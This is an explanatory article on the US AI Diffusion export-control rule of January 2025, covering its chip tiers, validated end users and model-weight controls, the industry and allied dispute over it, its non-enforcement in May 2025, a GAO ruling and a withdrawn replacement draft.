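# The US AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 and its rescission

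## What the January 2025 rule required

The AI Diffusion Rule is a US regulation on the export of advanced chips that train and run large AI models, and of the most powerful closed models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued it as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) a week before the Biden administration left office. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

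An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item abroad. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) list the items that need one. They apply outside the United States too, so a seller may need a licence to ship an item from one foreign country to another, or to transfer it to a new owner within one. The EAR also cover chips from foreign factories if their makers used certain American technology.

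In October 2022 BIS began requiring licences to send China advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. It feared that Chinese military and intelligence services would use them for weapons design, battlefield decisions and mass surveillance. A year later it extended the chip controls to other "destinations of concern" (Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 in the EAR). Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS also began requiring licences for certain sales anywhere in the world to companies based in a D:5 country or Macau.

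According to BIS, two problems remained. First, chips were still being diverted to buyers barred from having them. Public reporting had identified Chinese companies that bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. Second, the earlier controls were designed to keep even small numbers of chips from dangerous buyers, but they did little to limit very large numbers going to everyone else, and a developer needs a very large number of chips in one place to train a leading model.

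### The licence requirement and the three groups of countries

Under the BIS rule, exporting an advanced AI chip to any country would require a licence unless the export qualified for a licence exception. An exception is a standing permission to ship without applying if the seller and buyer meet stated conditions.

Whether a chip counts as advanced depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The formal definition is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, where MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula includes the 2 because data sheets count each step as two operations. The main threshold is 4,800, which a chip reaches at 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second (300 × 16 = 4,800). Chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 also qualify if their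 TPP per square millimetre is high enough.

Nvidia's H100, a standard data-centre chip of the time, runs at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Dividing the rule's limits by that number converts them into H100s. The White House stated the limits in unnamed "advanced GPUs" in a fact sheet released with the rule, and its figures imply a chip with the same performance. The legal limits are in TPP, though, so a chip twice as fast counts twice as much toward them.

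The rule divided countries into three groups, and a destination's group affected how hard it was to get a licence or avoid needing one. Commentators soon called the groups "tiers", a word that does not come from the rule.

Tier 1 was the United States and 18 allies. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Italy, Spain, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The others were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS chose places whose governments had measures against diversion and whose companies, in its judgement, would use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. Buyers there could receive unlimited chips under a licence exception, but with conditions that the White House's summary, "no restrictions", left out. The buyer had to certify once that it would not pass the chips to companies from outside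 Tier 1 or rent them to such companies for training a frontier model. For buyers receiving 253 million TPP or more (about 16,000 H100s), the seller had to file that certificate with BIS. The exception also depended on where the buyer's parent company was based, so the German subsidiary of an Indian firm could not use it.

Tier 3 consisted of Macau and the countries in Group D:5. For these destinations, BIS kept its policy of reviewing license applications under a presumption of denial, which means it refuses them unless it finds a strong reason to approve. The same presumption applied to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Tier 3, wherever they operated.

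Tier 2 included all other countries, which were most of the world's, among them Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Most of the rule's provisions were designed for this tier.

### What a Tier 2 buyer could get

A separate exception for small buyers let each one receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips per calendar year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company's combined purchases from all sellers, so buyers could not avoid it by splitting an order. The buyer had to certify that it was still under the limit and buy directly from the exporter, not through a distributor. According to the White House, the overwhelming majority of chip orders were small enough to qualify.

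Above that amount, the seller needed a licence. BIS would apply a presumption of approval until the chips it had licensed for a country reached that country's allocation of 790 million TPP, or 50,000 H100s, and a policy of denial after that. The allocation covered the whole period from 2025 to 2027 and was the same for every Tier 2 country. Each application had to include a purchase order, and the licence would generally last one year instead of the usual four, so a seller could not easily reserve part of an allocation for customers it had not yet found.

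A government could raise its country's allocation to as much as 1.58 billion TPP, twice the original amount, by assuring Washington that it would protect the chips. The White House described these arrangements more broadly, as aligning a country's export controls, technology security and clean energy efforts with those of the United States. The rule's list of qualifying countries was empty in January 2025.

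Two further exceptions allowed ordinary trade to continue. Private companies outside Tier 3 could receive chips for developing, producing or storing chips and computers, as long as they did not use the chips they received to train models. These shipments did not count against the country's allocation. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres could also go to Tier 1 and Tier 2 countries without a licence.

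### Validated end users

Anyone who wanted to build data centres at large scale in Tier 2 needed to become a validated end user (VEU), a data-centre operator that BIS has approved in advance to receive chips without a licence for each shipment. BIS had opened this scheme to data centres in October 2024, and the AI Diffusion Rule divided it into two categories.

Universal status was for companies from Tier 1, in practice mainly the big American cloud companies. One approval would let such a company build data centres anywhere outside Tier 3. The company could keep no more than 25 per cent of its total AI computing power outside the Tier 1 countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside them. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. These limits were shares of everything the company and its affiliates owned, with no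 absolute cap on foreign data centres, so a company could build more in Tier 2 by building more at home.

National status was open to companies from Tier 1 or Tier 2 and covered one country at a time. Its absolute ceiling started at 633 million TPP in the first quarter of 2025. The ceiling then rose each quarter by the equivalent of about 20,000 H100s until early 2026, and by about 50,000 after that, up to 5.064 billion TPP in 2027. BIS based the schedule on its own estimate of how large a cluster the most advanced models would need, and the ceilings were to stay roughly 12 months, or one generation, behind that estimate.

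| Route for a Tier 2 country | Limit in TPP | In H100s, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exception, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country allocation, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Country allocation with government assurances | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| National VEU, first quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| National VEU, last quarter of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
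| National VEU, last quarter of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
| National VEU, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

The ceilings for national VEUs applied per company and per country, and one country could host several of these companies. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), chips bought by national VEUs, by universal VEUs or through small orders did not count against the country's allocation. The 50,000-chip cap therefore limited what a country's unvalidated buyers could get through ordinary licences, not the country's total imports.

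Validation required operators to meet a long list of security conditions. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archive copy of the regulatory text, gives them in full. Operators could have no ties to foreign military and intelligence bodies that the EAR restricts. They had to rid their supply chains of advanced chips and networking equipment made by Tier 3 manufacturers. Their data centres had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest standard that the US government sets for commercial cloud services, and an outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Each building needed a server core without windows, and either a guard patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes. Operators could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for a Tier 3 government, military or intelligence service. Twice a year they had to account to BIS for the chips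 at each facility. National applicants also had to give BIS a list of customers and show how they could verify that the chips had not left the country, for instance by measuring how long a signal takes to reach a nearby secure server.

The two conditions that mattered most to what the scheme could achieve restricted training. Without permission from BIS, a validated operator could not train a model above the rule's frontier threshold at a site outside Tier 1, or for a customer from outside Tier 1. It could run such models for customers and do limited further training on them. Tier 2 countries could therefore host very large data centres, but by default the most advanced models could not be trained there.

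National status for a Tier 2 company also depended on an arrangement between its government and the United States, and the company could lose the status if either side withdrew. (The text is not quite consistent, since another passage states that the US "may" seek assurances before granting national status.) Even under a general formula, then, the largest local projects in Tier 2 would still have depended on negotiation with Washington.

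### Three orders in one country

Take a Tier 2 country that has signed nothing with Washington, and three buyers based there.

Under the rule, a university could order 1,000 H100s without a licence, because the order's 15.8 million TPP was well under the low-volume limit. The university had to sign the certificate, and the exporter had to notify BIS before shipping because the order exceeded 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 chips. The order did not count against the country's allocation, and the university could buy another 700 chips in the same year.

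If a telecoms company orders 20,000 chips, the order totals 316 million TPP, almost 12 times the low-volume limit. The exporter applies for a licence, attaches the purchase order and can expect approval, but the order uses 40 per cent of what the country may receive under ordinary licences until the end of 2027. A second order of the same size would fit, but a third would not, because only 10,000 chips' worth would be left. With the full increase for government assurances, the country could take five such orders.

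A third company plans a data centre with 100,000 H100s, or 1.58 billion TPP. This is twice the country's allocation, so the company cannot get enough chips through ordinary licences. Even a doubled allocation would be enough only if nobody else in the country had bought any chips. The company therefore needs national VEU status, and its government must first reach an arrangement with the United States. If the company had held that status from the start, it could have installed 40,000 chips in the first quarter of 2025 and all 100,000 by the fourth.

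Alternatively, an American cloud company with universal status could build the same data centre. To stay within the 7 per cent limit, it would have to own chips equal to at least 1.4 million H100s worldwide. The White House expected 7 per cent to come to "hundreds of thousands of chips" for such companies, which implies that each would own several million. Few companies could have used this route at full scale.

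### The control on model weights

The rule also imposed the first US export control on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and more easily remove its developer's safeguards. Unlike chips, weights can be copied any number of times and sent anywhere in the world in moments, so in the Bureau of Industry and Security's view a single leak could be permanent.

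BIS controlled the weights of closed models, meaning models whose developers had not published them, if training took 10^26 or more operations. It used training computation as a proxy for capability because the two rise together, but left open the possibility of adopting a better measure later. It considered controls below this threshold pointless because companies already stored such models' weights around the world and foreign developers already offered comparable models.

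The rule included a method for counting training operations. For a simple network with N learned parameters, each piece of training data takes 2N operations on the way forward through the network and 4N on the way back, so training on D pieces of data takes 6ND. By that formula, a model with one trillion parameters would exceed the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, the word fragments on which language models train. Later fine-tuning counted towards the total. If a single unpublished model generated the data for more than a tenth of the training, the developer also had to add the operations used to generate the data and to train that other model. Without this provision, a developer could have used a large model to train a smaller one and exported the smaller one freely.

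The rule exempted open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. BIS knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations at the time, and judged the best of them weaker than the best closed models. It also thought they benefited independent safety researchers and small companies (its example was translation software). A developer could train an open model further and remain exempt, provided the additional training stayed under 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the effective threshold, whichever was higher.

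The effective threshold could rise as open models improved. The control did not cover a closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the most capable open model using the best published methods. If matching that open model took at least 3 × 10^26 operations, for example, closed models below that figure would have been exempt, since stealing one would have offered little advantage over downloading the open model. Later improvements in training methods could not lower the threshold. Progress in open models would therefore have kept narrowing the control to the few closed models ahead of them.

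For model weights above the threshold, licensing depended more on the recipient than on the destination. Companies based in Tier 1 could receive them under a licence exception, even at a site in a Tier 2 country if the site met the security conditions. Any company based outside Tier 1 faced a presumption of denial, whether it was from India, Poland or China. The control also covered models that foreign developers trained abroad using advanced chips subject to the EAR. Customers anywhere could still use a model remotely through an app or a programming interface, because the weights stay on the provider's servers.

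BIS warned cloud companies of a "substantial risk" that model weights would be exported to a country for which a licence was needed if they trained a model above the threshold for a customer from outside Tier 1, or for such a customer's American subsidiary. The cloud company should ask whether the customer meant to export the model and, if so, apply for a licence or tell the customer to. If it trained the model anyway and the weights were exported illegally, it could be liable for aiding the violation.

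### When the requirements were to start

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, two days before it appeared in the Federal Register. Companies could use the new exceptions straight away, and BIS counted licensed chips against the allocations from January, but nobody had to comply until 15 May 2025. Shipments already on their way that day had until 16 June to arrive. BIS allowed until 15 January 2026 to meet the conditions on data-centre security, the protection of weights and the vetting of staff. It also invited public comments until 15 May, the day the licence requirements were due to take effect.

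## The dispute over the rule, January to May 2025

The Biden officials who issued the AI Diffusion Rule knew that the next administration would decide whether to keep or change it, and one of them told reporters to expect changes (The Washington Times, 2025). During the 120 days before companies had to comply, supporters and opponents of the rule tried to persuade the Trump administration, and both presented their position as the way to stay ahead of China.

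### The case for limits

Officials presented the rule as urgent. A senior White House official said American models were 6 to 18 months ahead of Chinese ones and called the lead fragile (Defense One, 2025). Axios reported an official's warning that if the new administration froze the controls, China would stockpile American hardware and try to set up computing centres in third countries for remote use.

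They also wanted a say in where the largest data centres were built. The White House said that the United States must not "offshore" AI. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and close allies. This aim rested on the premise, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) spelled out, that the next major advances in AI would probably come from scale, meaning more computing power, data and users. Harithas (2025) pointed out in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), that companies left to themselves build where power is cheap and subsidies are generous, and Washington may not trust the governments of those places.

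Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to the research organisation RAND, said on the ChinaTalk podcast's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that the practical reason to cap whole countries instead of catching smugglers was that BIS has few enforcement staff and does not know where the world's chips are, so it cannot inspect every data centre. He thought the government could find out where the chips are only through a worldwide scheme. Harithas said the caps would reduce the surplus of chips that might eventually reach China, so BIS would not have to police every site. Lennart Heim of RAND said on the same podcast that the rule could also reduce paperwork for some companies. Microsoft had needed a licence for every shipment to the United Arab Emirates, and universal VEU status would have replaced these with one approval.

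Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, backed the rule in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which it sent to BIS on 29 April. Its main economic argument was that chips and electrical grid equipment were too scarce for companies to build enough data centres both at home and abroad in the near term. Anthropic said that without limits, the United States might depend on foreign data centres within three to five years, much as it had come to depend on China for solar panels and batteries that Americans first developed.

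The company also argued that the existing controls were working. It quoted the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who had called the chip embargo DeepSeek's main constraint. It also cited estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the computation used for training had grown about fivefold a year at American labs since late 2021, and about threefold a year at Chinese labs. At those rates, the ratio of American to Chinese training computation would grow more than fourfold in three years.

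Anthropic wanted changes to the rule, most of which would have made it stricter. It proposed letting Tier 2 countries with strong controls move up a tier, but requiring countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with Washington before hosting more than 50,000 chips from US companies. It also wanted BIS to lower the 1,700-chip limit for orders without a licence, and Congress and the administration to give BIS more money for enforcement. Anthropic opposed pausing the rule while officials made these changes, because Chinese firms were already stockpiling chips ahead of the May deadline. The company also had a commercial interest, because it competes with Chinese developers and needs the same scarce chips that the caps would have kept from foreign buyers.

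Supporters of limits disagreed on the details. A proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, would have kept cap-like limits for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia but made small orders easier (CNAS, 2025).

### The companies' objections

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips the rule covered and sells them worldwide, had the most obvious reason to object. In January its head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, called the rule "sweeping overreach" that was drafted in secret, would weaken American competitiveness and would "do nothing to enhance U.S. security". He also said it would control technology already found in gaming PCs. Heim pointed out that this was misleading, because gamers in Tier 2 countries could still buy graphics cards.

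The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99 per cent of the American chip industry by revenue, found more specific faults. It said a fixed allocation would encourage companies to apply early and for more than they needed, partly to shut out competitors. India and Luxembourg would get the same allocation. A replacement for a failed chip could count against the cap, and the exception for chip manufacturing did not cover repairs, because the EAR class repair as a "use" of a product. BIS could have fixed most of these drafting problems without giving up caps.

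Oracle, a large cloud company, wanted the government to withdraw the rule and start again. In *America Last*, Oracle's executive vice-president, Glueck (2025), called the rule market allocation disguised as export control. Glueck calculated that a company that placed the maximum 7 per cent in each Tier 2 country would reach the 25 per cent limit after three and a half countries, and concluded that most countries would get nothing from universal VEUs. But a company could have placed less than the maximum, such as 1 per cent in each of 25 countries.

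Glueck had a better argument about the percentages. A company that installed more chips in the United States, even for gaming, could have installed more in Malaysia, and the chips in Malaysia would have been just as dangerous. The percentages do little against diversion and make sense only as a way to preserve America's share of the world's computing power.

According to Harithas, Oracle planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia and would probably have exceeded the 7 per cent limit there. The company also disliked the security conditions. By Glueck's account, FedRAMP High requires a data centre to be under US jurisdiction, so no foreign site could meet the standard.

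Microsoft took a middle position. In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, published in February, it asked the government to keep the security standards and the restrictions on how customers used AI, but to drop the numerical limits and stop putting friendly countries in a second tier. It said that customers in those countries were no longer confident that they could buy enough computing power in the future, and that the rule would become a "gift" to China's AI sector. Microsoft was spending $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year and had just announced a $700 million expansion in Poland, a Tier 2 country. It also had less to fear from the security conditions than smaller companies did. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, predicted on ChinaTalk that companies with universal status would "benefit massively", and the Semiconductor Industry Association warned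 of a "global oligopoly" of large cloud providers.

The two sides also disagreed about how well the government had consulted industry. The president of the Semiconductor Industry Association complained in *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025) that officials had rushed the rule out without meaningful input from industry. The CCIA (2025), a trade association for computer and communications companies, and four other groups had raised the same concern in December 2024. According to Export Compliance Daily, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo replied that the department had "taken pains" to consult, and Sullivan said agencies had taken account of companies' views over eight months. Both accounts can be true, because officials held meetings but asked for formal public comments only after issuing the rule.

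Heim had not seen such a public backlash against export controls before, and was unsure whether the companies expected serious losses or just saw a chance to get rid of the rule under a new president. Goodrich suggested watching what the companies told shareholders, because some had publicly called earlier controls catastrophic and then reported no effect to investors.

### Would buyers have turned to Huawei?

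Nearly all the corporate opponents predicted that Tier 2 customers would buy Chinese technology if they could not get enough from America. For chips, this was a weak argument in 2025. Anthropic's comment compared Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 910C, with Nvidia's GB200:

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second | Power | Operations per second per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 780 trillion | 750 watts | 1.04 trillion |
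| Nvidia GB200 | 2,500 trillion | 1,200 watts | 2.08 trillion |

Glueck argued that a buyer with cheap electricity could make up for weaker chips by installing more of them. Anthropic acknowledged that Huawei's complete systems, which link hundreds of chips, nominally matched or exceeded Nvidia's. The important question was therefore how many chips Huawei could make, and the evidence suggested that it could not make enough. Anthropic cited an estimate that only about 20 per cent of Huawei's earlier 910B chips were made without defects. Chinese companies had also ordered 1.3 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip weak enough to sell legally in China until the Trump administration restricted it in April 2025. Some of them probably preferred Nvidia's software, but orders on that scale would have been unlikely if domestic alternatives were plentiful. If Huawei could not meet Chinese demand, it was unlikely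 to have many chips to export to Malaysia or Saudi Arabia.

Harithas, a critic of the rule, agreed that Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the short term, since it was one or two generations behind in both chip performance and manufacturing. The Semiconductor Industry Association cited Alibaba's overseas push and a new Huawei data centre in Egypt as evidence that Chinese cloud companies were expanding abroad. These examples showed ambition, but they did not show that Chinese companies could supply tens of thousands of advanced chips. After the rescission, Tom's Hardware's *America’s AI chip rules keep changing* said the rest of the world still needed American chips, though it warned that this would not last indefinitely. The opponents' case was stronger in the long term, because customers who doubt future supplies have a reason to help a rival grow.

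### Chinese open models

Harithas thought countries were more likely to turn to Chinese models than to Chinese chips. Tier 2 governments would resent being kept a generation behind and might build a "Third Way", a less advanced set of AI technologies that did not depend on Washington. They would have good reason to use open models, which the rule exempted, and China produced more of these than any other country. The rule could therefore have helped China to set the standard, although it was meant to secure American leadership.

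The exemption was probably a small part of this incentive, because no existing model had reached the rule's training threshold in January, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Chinese models would not have solved a shortage of chips either, because a DeepSeek model also needs chips to run. Customers in Tier 2 could also still use closed American models over the internet. The remaining argument is political, that governments that felt at Washington's mercy would want software that nobody could withdraw. This is plausible but hard to test, because the rule never applied long enough to show how they would respond.

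### How much smuggling was there?

Diversion was the strongest justification for requiring licences worldwide, but the public evidence consisted mostly of individual cases. Anthropic's comment listed several, some much weaker than others. In one, a woman hid about 200 Intel processors for ordinary computers in a false pregnancy bump. In another, 53,000 chips went to China through a South Korean company between 2020 and 2023. They were worth $12 million, or about $226 each, whereas an H100 cost more than $20,000, so they were not advanced AI chips.

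In a much more serious case, prosecutors in Singapore alleged that local firms had taken part in a $390 million scheme to supply DeepSeek with servers containing Nvidia chips. At the price Anthropic gave for H100s (about $40 million for 1,700), that sum would buy at most 16,600 of them, and fewer after subtracting the cost of the rest of the servers. Anthropic also cited reporting by The Information that several smuggling operations regularly handled deals worth more than $100 million.

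By comparison, Nvidia legally shipped about a million H20s to China in 2024, worth $12 billion. The alleged Singapore scheme was worth about 3 per cent as much, though the H100 is much better than the H20 for training large models. Known cases give only a minimum, because smugglers hide their sales. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of large AI computing systems, suggests that American controls may also have made Chinese owners of such systems more secretive, especially if they used smuggled chips. Chris McGuire, an analyst whom Tom's Hardware interviewed after the rescission, called diversion through third countries "real" and "big".

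Even if smuggling was widespread, the rule might not have stopped it. Front companies could have used the exception for small orders, and ten of them with no visible connection could together have bought $390 million worth of chips in a year. Anthropic wanted a lower limit because of this problem. Licensing and regular inventories would have given BIS much better information about large shipments, but BIS could have required both without setting a cap for each country.

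Chinese companies could also legally use advanced chips outside China by renting them. Patel said that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was among the largest customers of Oracle and Google's cloud services, and that Chinese companies were responsible for much of the data-centre construction in Malaysia. According to Fortune (2025), Sullivan said the rule would make it harder to evade controls through remote access. It would have done so mainly for the largest training runs. The White House intended to let Chinese customers keep using the chips for general purposes, such as banking and telecommunications.

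### Would the caps have limited many countries?

The rule's chip limits would probably not have constrained most countries soon. Harithas, using SemiAnalysis data, found that more than half of the world's AI data-centre capacity was in the United States and more than three-quarters in Tier 1 countries. In aggregate, the industry already met the percentages that the rule set for universal VEUs. Heim noted that until recently few clusters anywhere had contained more than 20,000 chips. The 50,000-chip allocation, which excluded small orders and chips for validated operators, was generous for a country with no large AI industry. Some countries would have gained from the rule. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and much of Central Asia had needed a licence for every advanced chip since 2023, and the rule would have let their small buyers order without one.

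In Malaysia, by contrast, projected demand far exceeded its chip allocation. Harithas cited projections that data-centre capacity there would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts by 2027, with nearly half of it suited to advanced Nvidia chips. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so the country's full allocation would have needed about 70 megawatts. A national VEU at its 2027 ceiling would have needed about 450 megawatts. Malaysia would therefore have needed several validated operators to complete its plans, and some of its largest expected tenants were Chinese. Harithas also expected serious effects in India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

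The caps would also have left countries further behind over time, because they fixed a country's total computing power while leading developers were building ever larger clusters. An allocation of 50,000 H100s had the same computing power as about 22,000 B200s, Nvidia's next chip, or 13,000 GB300s.

Brookings, another Washington think tank, warned that the rule would create a global scarcity of computing power. That overstates the rule's likely effect in its first few years. The caps would mainly have restricted the few countries with very large projects, where American officials also worried most about diversion and the loss of AI infrastructure. But BIS had applied them to about 150 countries, and many governments unlikely to reach their limits soon still had reason to feel insulted.

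### The cost of ranking allies

The rule split the European Union, placing ten member states in Tier 1 and the other 17, including Poland, Portugal, Greece and the three Baltic states, in Tier 2. The European Commission's *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, issued on the day of the announcement, objected that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk". *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*, published by Lithuania's foreign ministry, warned of artificial divisions in the single market. Members of the European Parliament (2025) raised the same objection in a question to the Commission. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), which represents the European technology industry, complained that the rule treated NATO allies unequally.

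The Semiconductor Industry Association said that more than 20 NATO allies were in Tier 2, but the correct number was 19, still more than half of the alliance. BIS had general criteria for Tier 1 but did not publish an assessment of each country. Harithas inferred that some allies were left out of Tier 1 because the US government doubted their ability to enforce export controls. Glueck noted that a leaked draft had listed 20 countries in the top group and asked what Switzerland and Poland had done in the two weeks before they were dropped.

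Estonia's allocation was as large as India's, so the limit was hardly a practical hardship. The division of the single market was a more concrete problem, since a Polish company could not use the Tier 1 exception even for a data centre in Germany. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* described the benefit of worldwide restrictions as leverage to make operators report where their chips were in return for exemptions. That leverage mattered in Malaysia or the Gulf, but no public evidence showed a comparable diversion problem in the Baltic states. By putting Estonia in Tier 2, BIS therefore strained diplomatic relations for little visible security benefit.

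The size of that harm is hard to judge because Europeans had other complaints. CERRE's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026) notes that Washington had already pressed the Netherlands to stop selling advanced chip-making machines to China, and that coordination with Europe was limited even under Biden. Bermingham's *EU to curb AI chip flows to China* (2025) reports that in August 2025, after the rescission, the EU agreed as part of a trade deal to buy $40 billion of American AI chips and adopt security standards to prevent leakage. Washington therefore got a promise of security cooperation without the tiers, though during negotiations over tariffs.

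### The decision of May 2025

The Trump administration could have amended the rule. Rhodium Group saw a clear overlap between the rule's aims and the administration's "America First" policy on AI, and both Microsoft and Anthropic had suggested changes that would have kept much of it. But the rule was politically weak. Republicans had campaigned against Biden's AI policies, and Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, criticised the rule when it came out. Axios, however, counted China hawks in Congress among the rule's winners, since they had pressed Biden for firm limits.

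On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and, according to Morrison Foerster, issue a replacement later. The administration said the rule would have burdened companies with new requirements, stifled American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

The companies and allied governments had made all three complaints. The burden was real, particularly for smaller cloud providers, and so was the offence to allies. The claim about innovation was weaker, because the rule did not limit computing power inside the United States and Anthropic expected the caps to leave American developers with more chips. None of the three reasons concerned where the largest data centres should be. The administration negotiated that separately with individual Gulf governments the same week.

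## What the rescission did in law, and the search for a replacement

The May 2025 announcement did not repeal the AI Diffusion Rule, because an agency normally has to issue a new regulation to undo an existing one. BIS did not do that until 19 November 2026, so the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for 18 months while BIS declined to apply it.

### The announcement of May 2025

BIS issued the press release in two versions. In a PDF dated 12 May, it said it had "initiated" a rescission, and on a web page of 13 May, it said it had "announced" one. In both, it said it had told enforcement staff not to enforce the rule, and it promised to publish a formal rescission and a replacement. Commerce later explained that it had only begun the repeal process.

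BIS published three guidance documents alongside the press release. The first warned that Huawei's Ascend chips had probably been made in breach of US export controls, so companies using them anywhere in the world risked breaking the law. The second told suppliers that they might need a licence if they knew that an AI model being trained for Chinese parties would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The third listed warning signs of diversion. All three interpreted older parts of the EAR, so the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule did not affect them.

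### The Government Accountability Office decision

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to send every new rule to both houses of Congress and to the head of GAO before it can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to disapprove the rule by a special procedure. BIS had not sent the announcement to Congress or GAO.

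GAO's general counsel replied on 12 May 2026 in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), treating the planned repeal and the order not to enforce as separate actions. Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to repeal the rule, so there was no final repeal for Congress to review. The order not to enforce was already final. It applied to everyone subject to the AI Diffusion Rule, governed future conduct and carried out a new policy, so it met the legal definition of a rule.

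Commerce argued that the press release was only the start of a process. It cited a court test under which an agency's action is final only if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. GAO answered that this test determines whether courts can review an action, not whether Congress can. GAO also did not consider the order provisional, since BIS had neither published a draft nor asked for comments.

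Commerce's better argument was that it had only described how it would use its enforcement discretion. Under the Congressional Review Act, agencies do not have to submit to Congress internal procedures that do not substantially affect outsiders. GAO had applied this exemption when the Department of Education spent 12 months not penalising borrowers who missed student loan payments, because payments were still due and interest still accrued. GAO thought the chip case was closer to one in which a regulator used a press statement to drop a reporting requirement for credit unions. BIS had set aside a whole set of licensing duties and exceptions, and Commerce had said this would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

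GAO's reasoning is a little awkward, because GAO held both that the AI Diffusion Rule remained in effect and that BIS had eliminated the obligations under it. If the obligations still existed in law, Commerce could fairly say it had changed only the chance of punishment. But exporters had good reason to treat an open-ended promise not to enforce any of the rule as a repeal. If agencies could make such promises without telling Congress, they would have little need to repeal rules formally.

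The decision did not make BIS start enforcing the rule. Congress could have passed a resolution against the non-enforcement policy, but it would have needed President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. The resolution would also have revived a rule that many Republicans disliked.

### What exporters risked

The law firm Pillsbury told clients after the decision that the rule was still legally in effect and that they should keep checking their transactions against it. The government has five years to bring a case under the export control statute, so a later administration could in principle pursue sales that BIS had chosen to ignore.

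Suppose an exporter sold 5,000 H100s to an Indian company in June 2025 without a licence. The order was about three times the rule's limit for small buyers, so the rule as written required a licence. BIS would not have acted, but the exporter could still face penalties until June 2030. Other companies might also be liable, because General Prohibition 10 of the EAR forbids anyone to sell, move, finance or service an item they know was exported illegally.

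The exporter would have a good defence, since BIS had publicly said it would not enforce the rule. Pillsbury thought companies could arguably claim to have relied on the press release, but still advised them to assess the risk. The risk was probably small for an ordinary sale to a trusted customer. It was greater when the buyer might have had Chinese owners, because BIS was still enforcing other rules that applied to those sales.

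### The withdrawn replacement

Commerce had promised a much simpler rule. On 26 February 2026, a draft called "AI Action Plan Implementation" appeared on the website of the White House office that reviews regulations, and Commerce withdrew it on 13 March without giving a reason (Freifeld, 2026, *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*, Reuters).

The draft would have set conditions by order size. For exports of 200,000 chips or more, officials considered requiring foreign countries to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees, according to a document that Reuters saw. Press accounts also described a lower threshold of about 1,000 chips and a middle range. The exact thresholds are uncertain because these reports described a draft that officials were still debating.

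A threshold based on the number of chips is also hard to compare with the AI Diffusion Rule's limits, which were based on computing power. Two hundred thousand H100s would have been less than two-thirds of what a national VEU could have installed in one country by 2027. The same number of GB300s would have had the computing power of about 770,000 H100s, more than twice that limit.

The draft dropped the three tiers but, like the Biden rule, made large exports depend on promises from foreign governments. It also added a demand for investment. In early March Commerce said it would not bring back anything like Biden's "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" framework, though people familiar with the draft told Reuters that the draft seemed burdensome too. A former official attributed the withdrawal to disagreement within the administration about how to combine AI dominance with national security.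 That explanation fits the record, since the two aims conflict most over the largest orders.

### Chinese subsidiaries abroad

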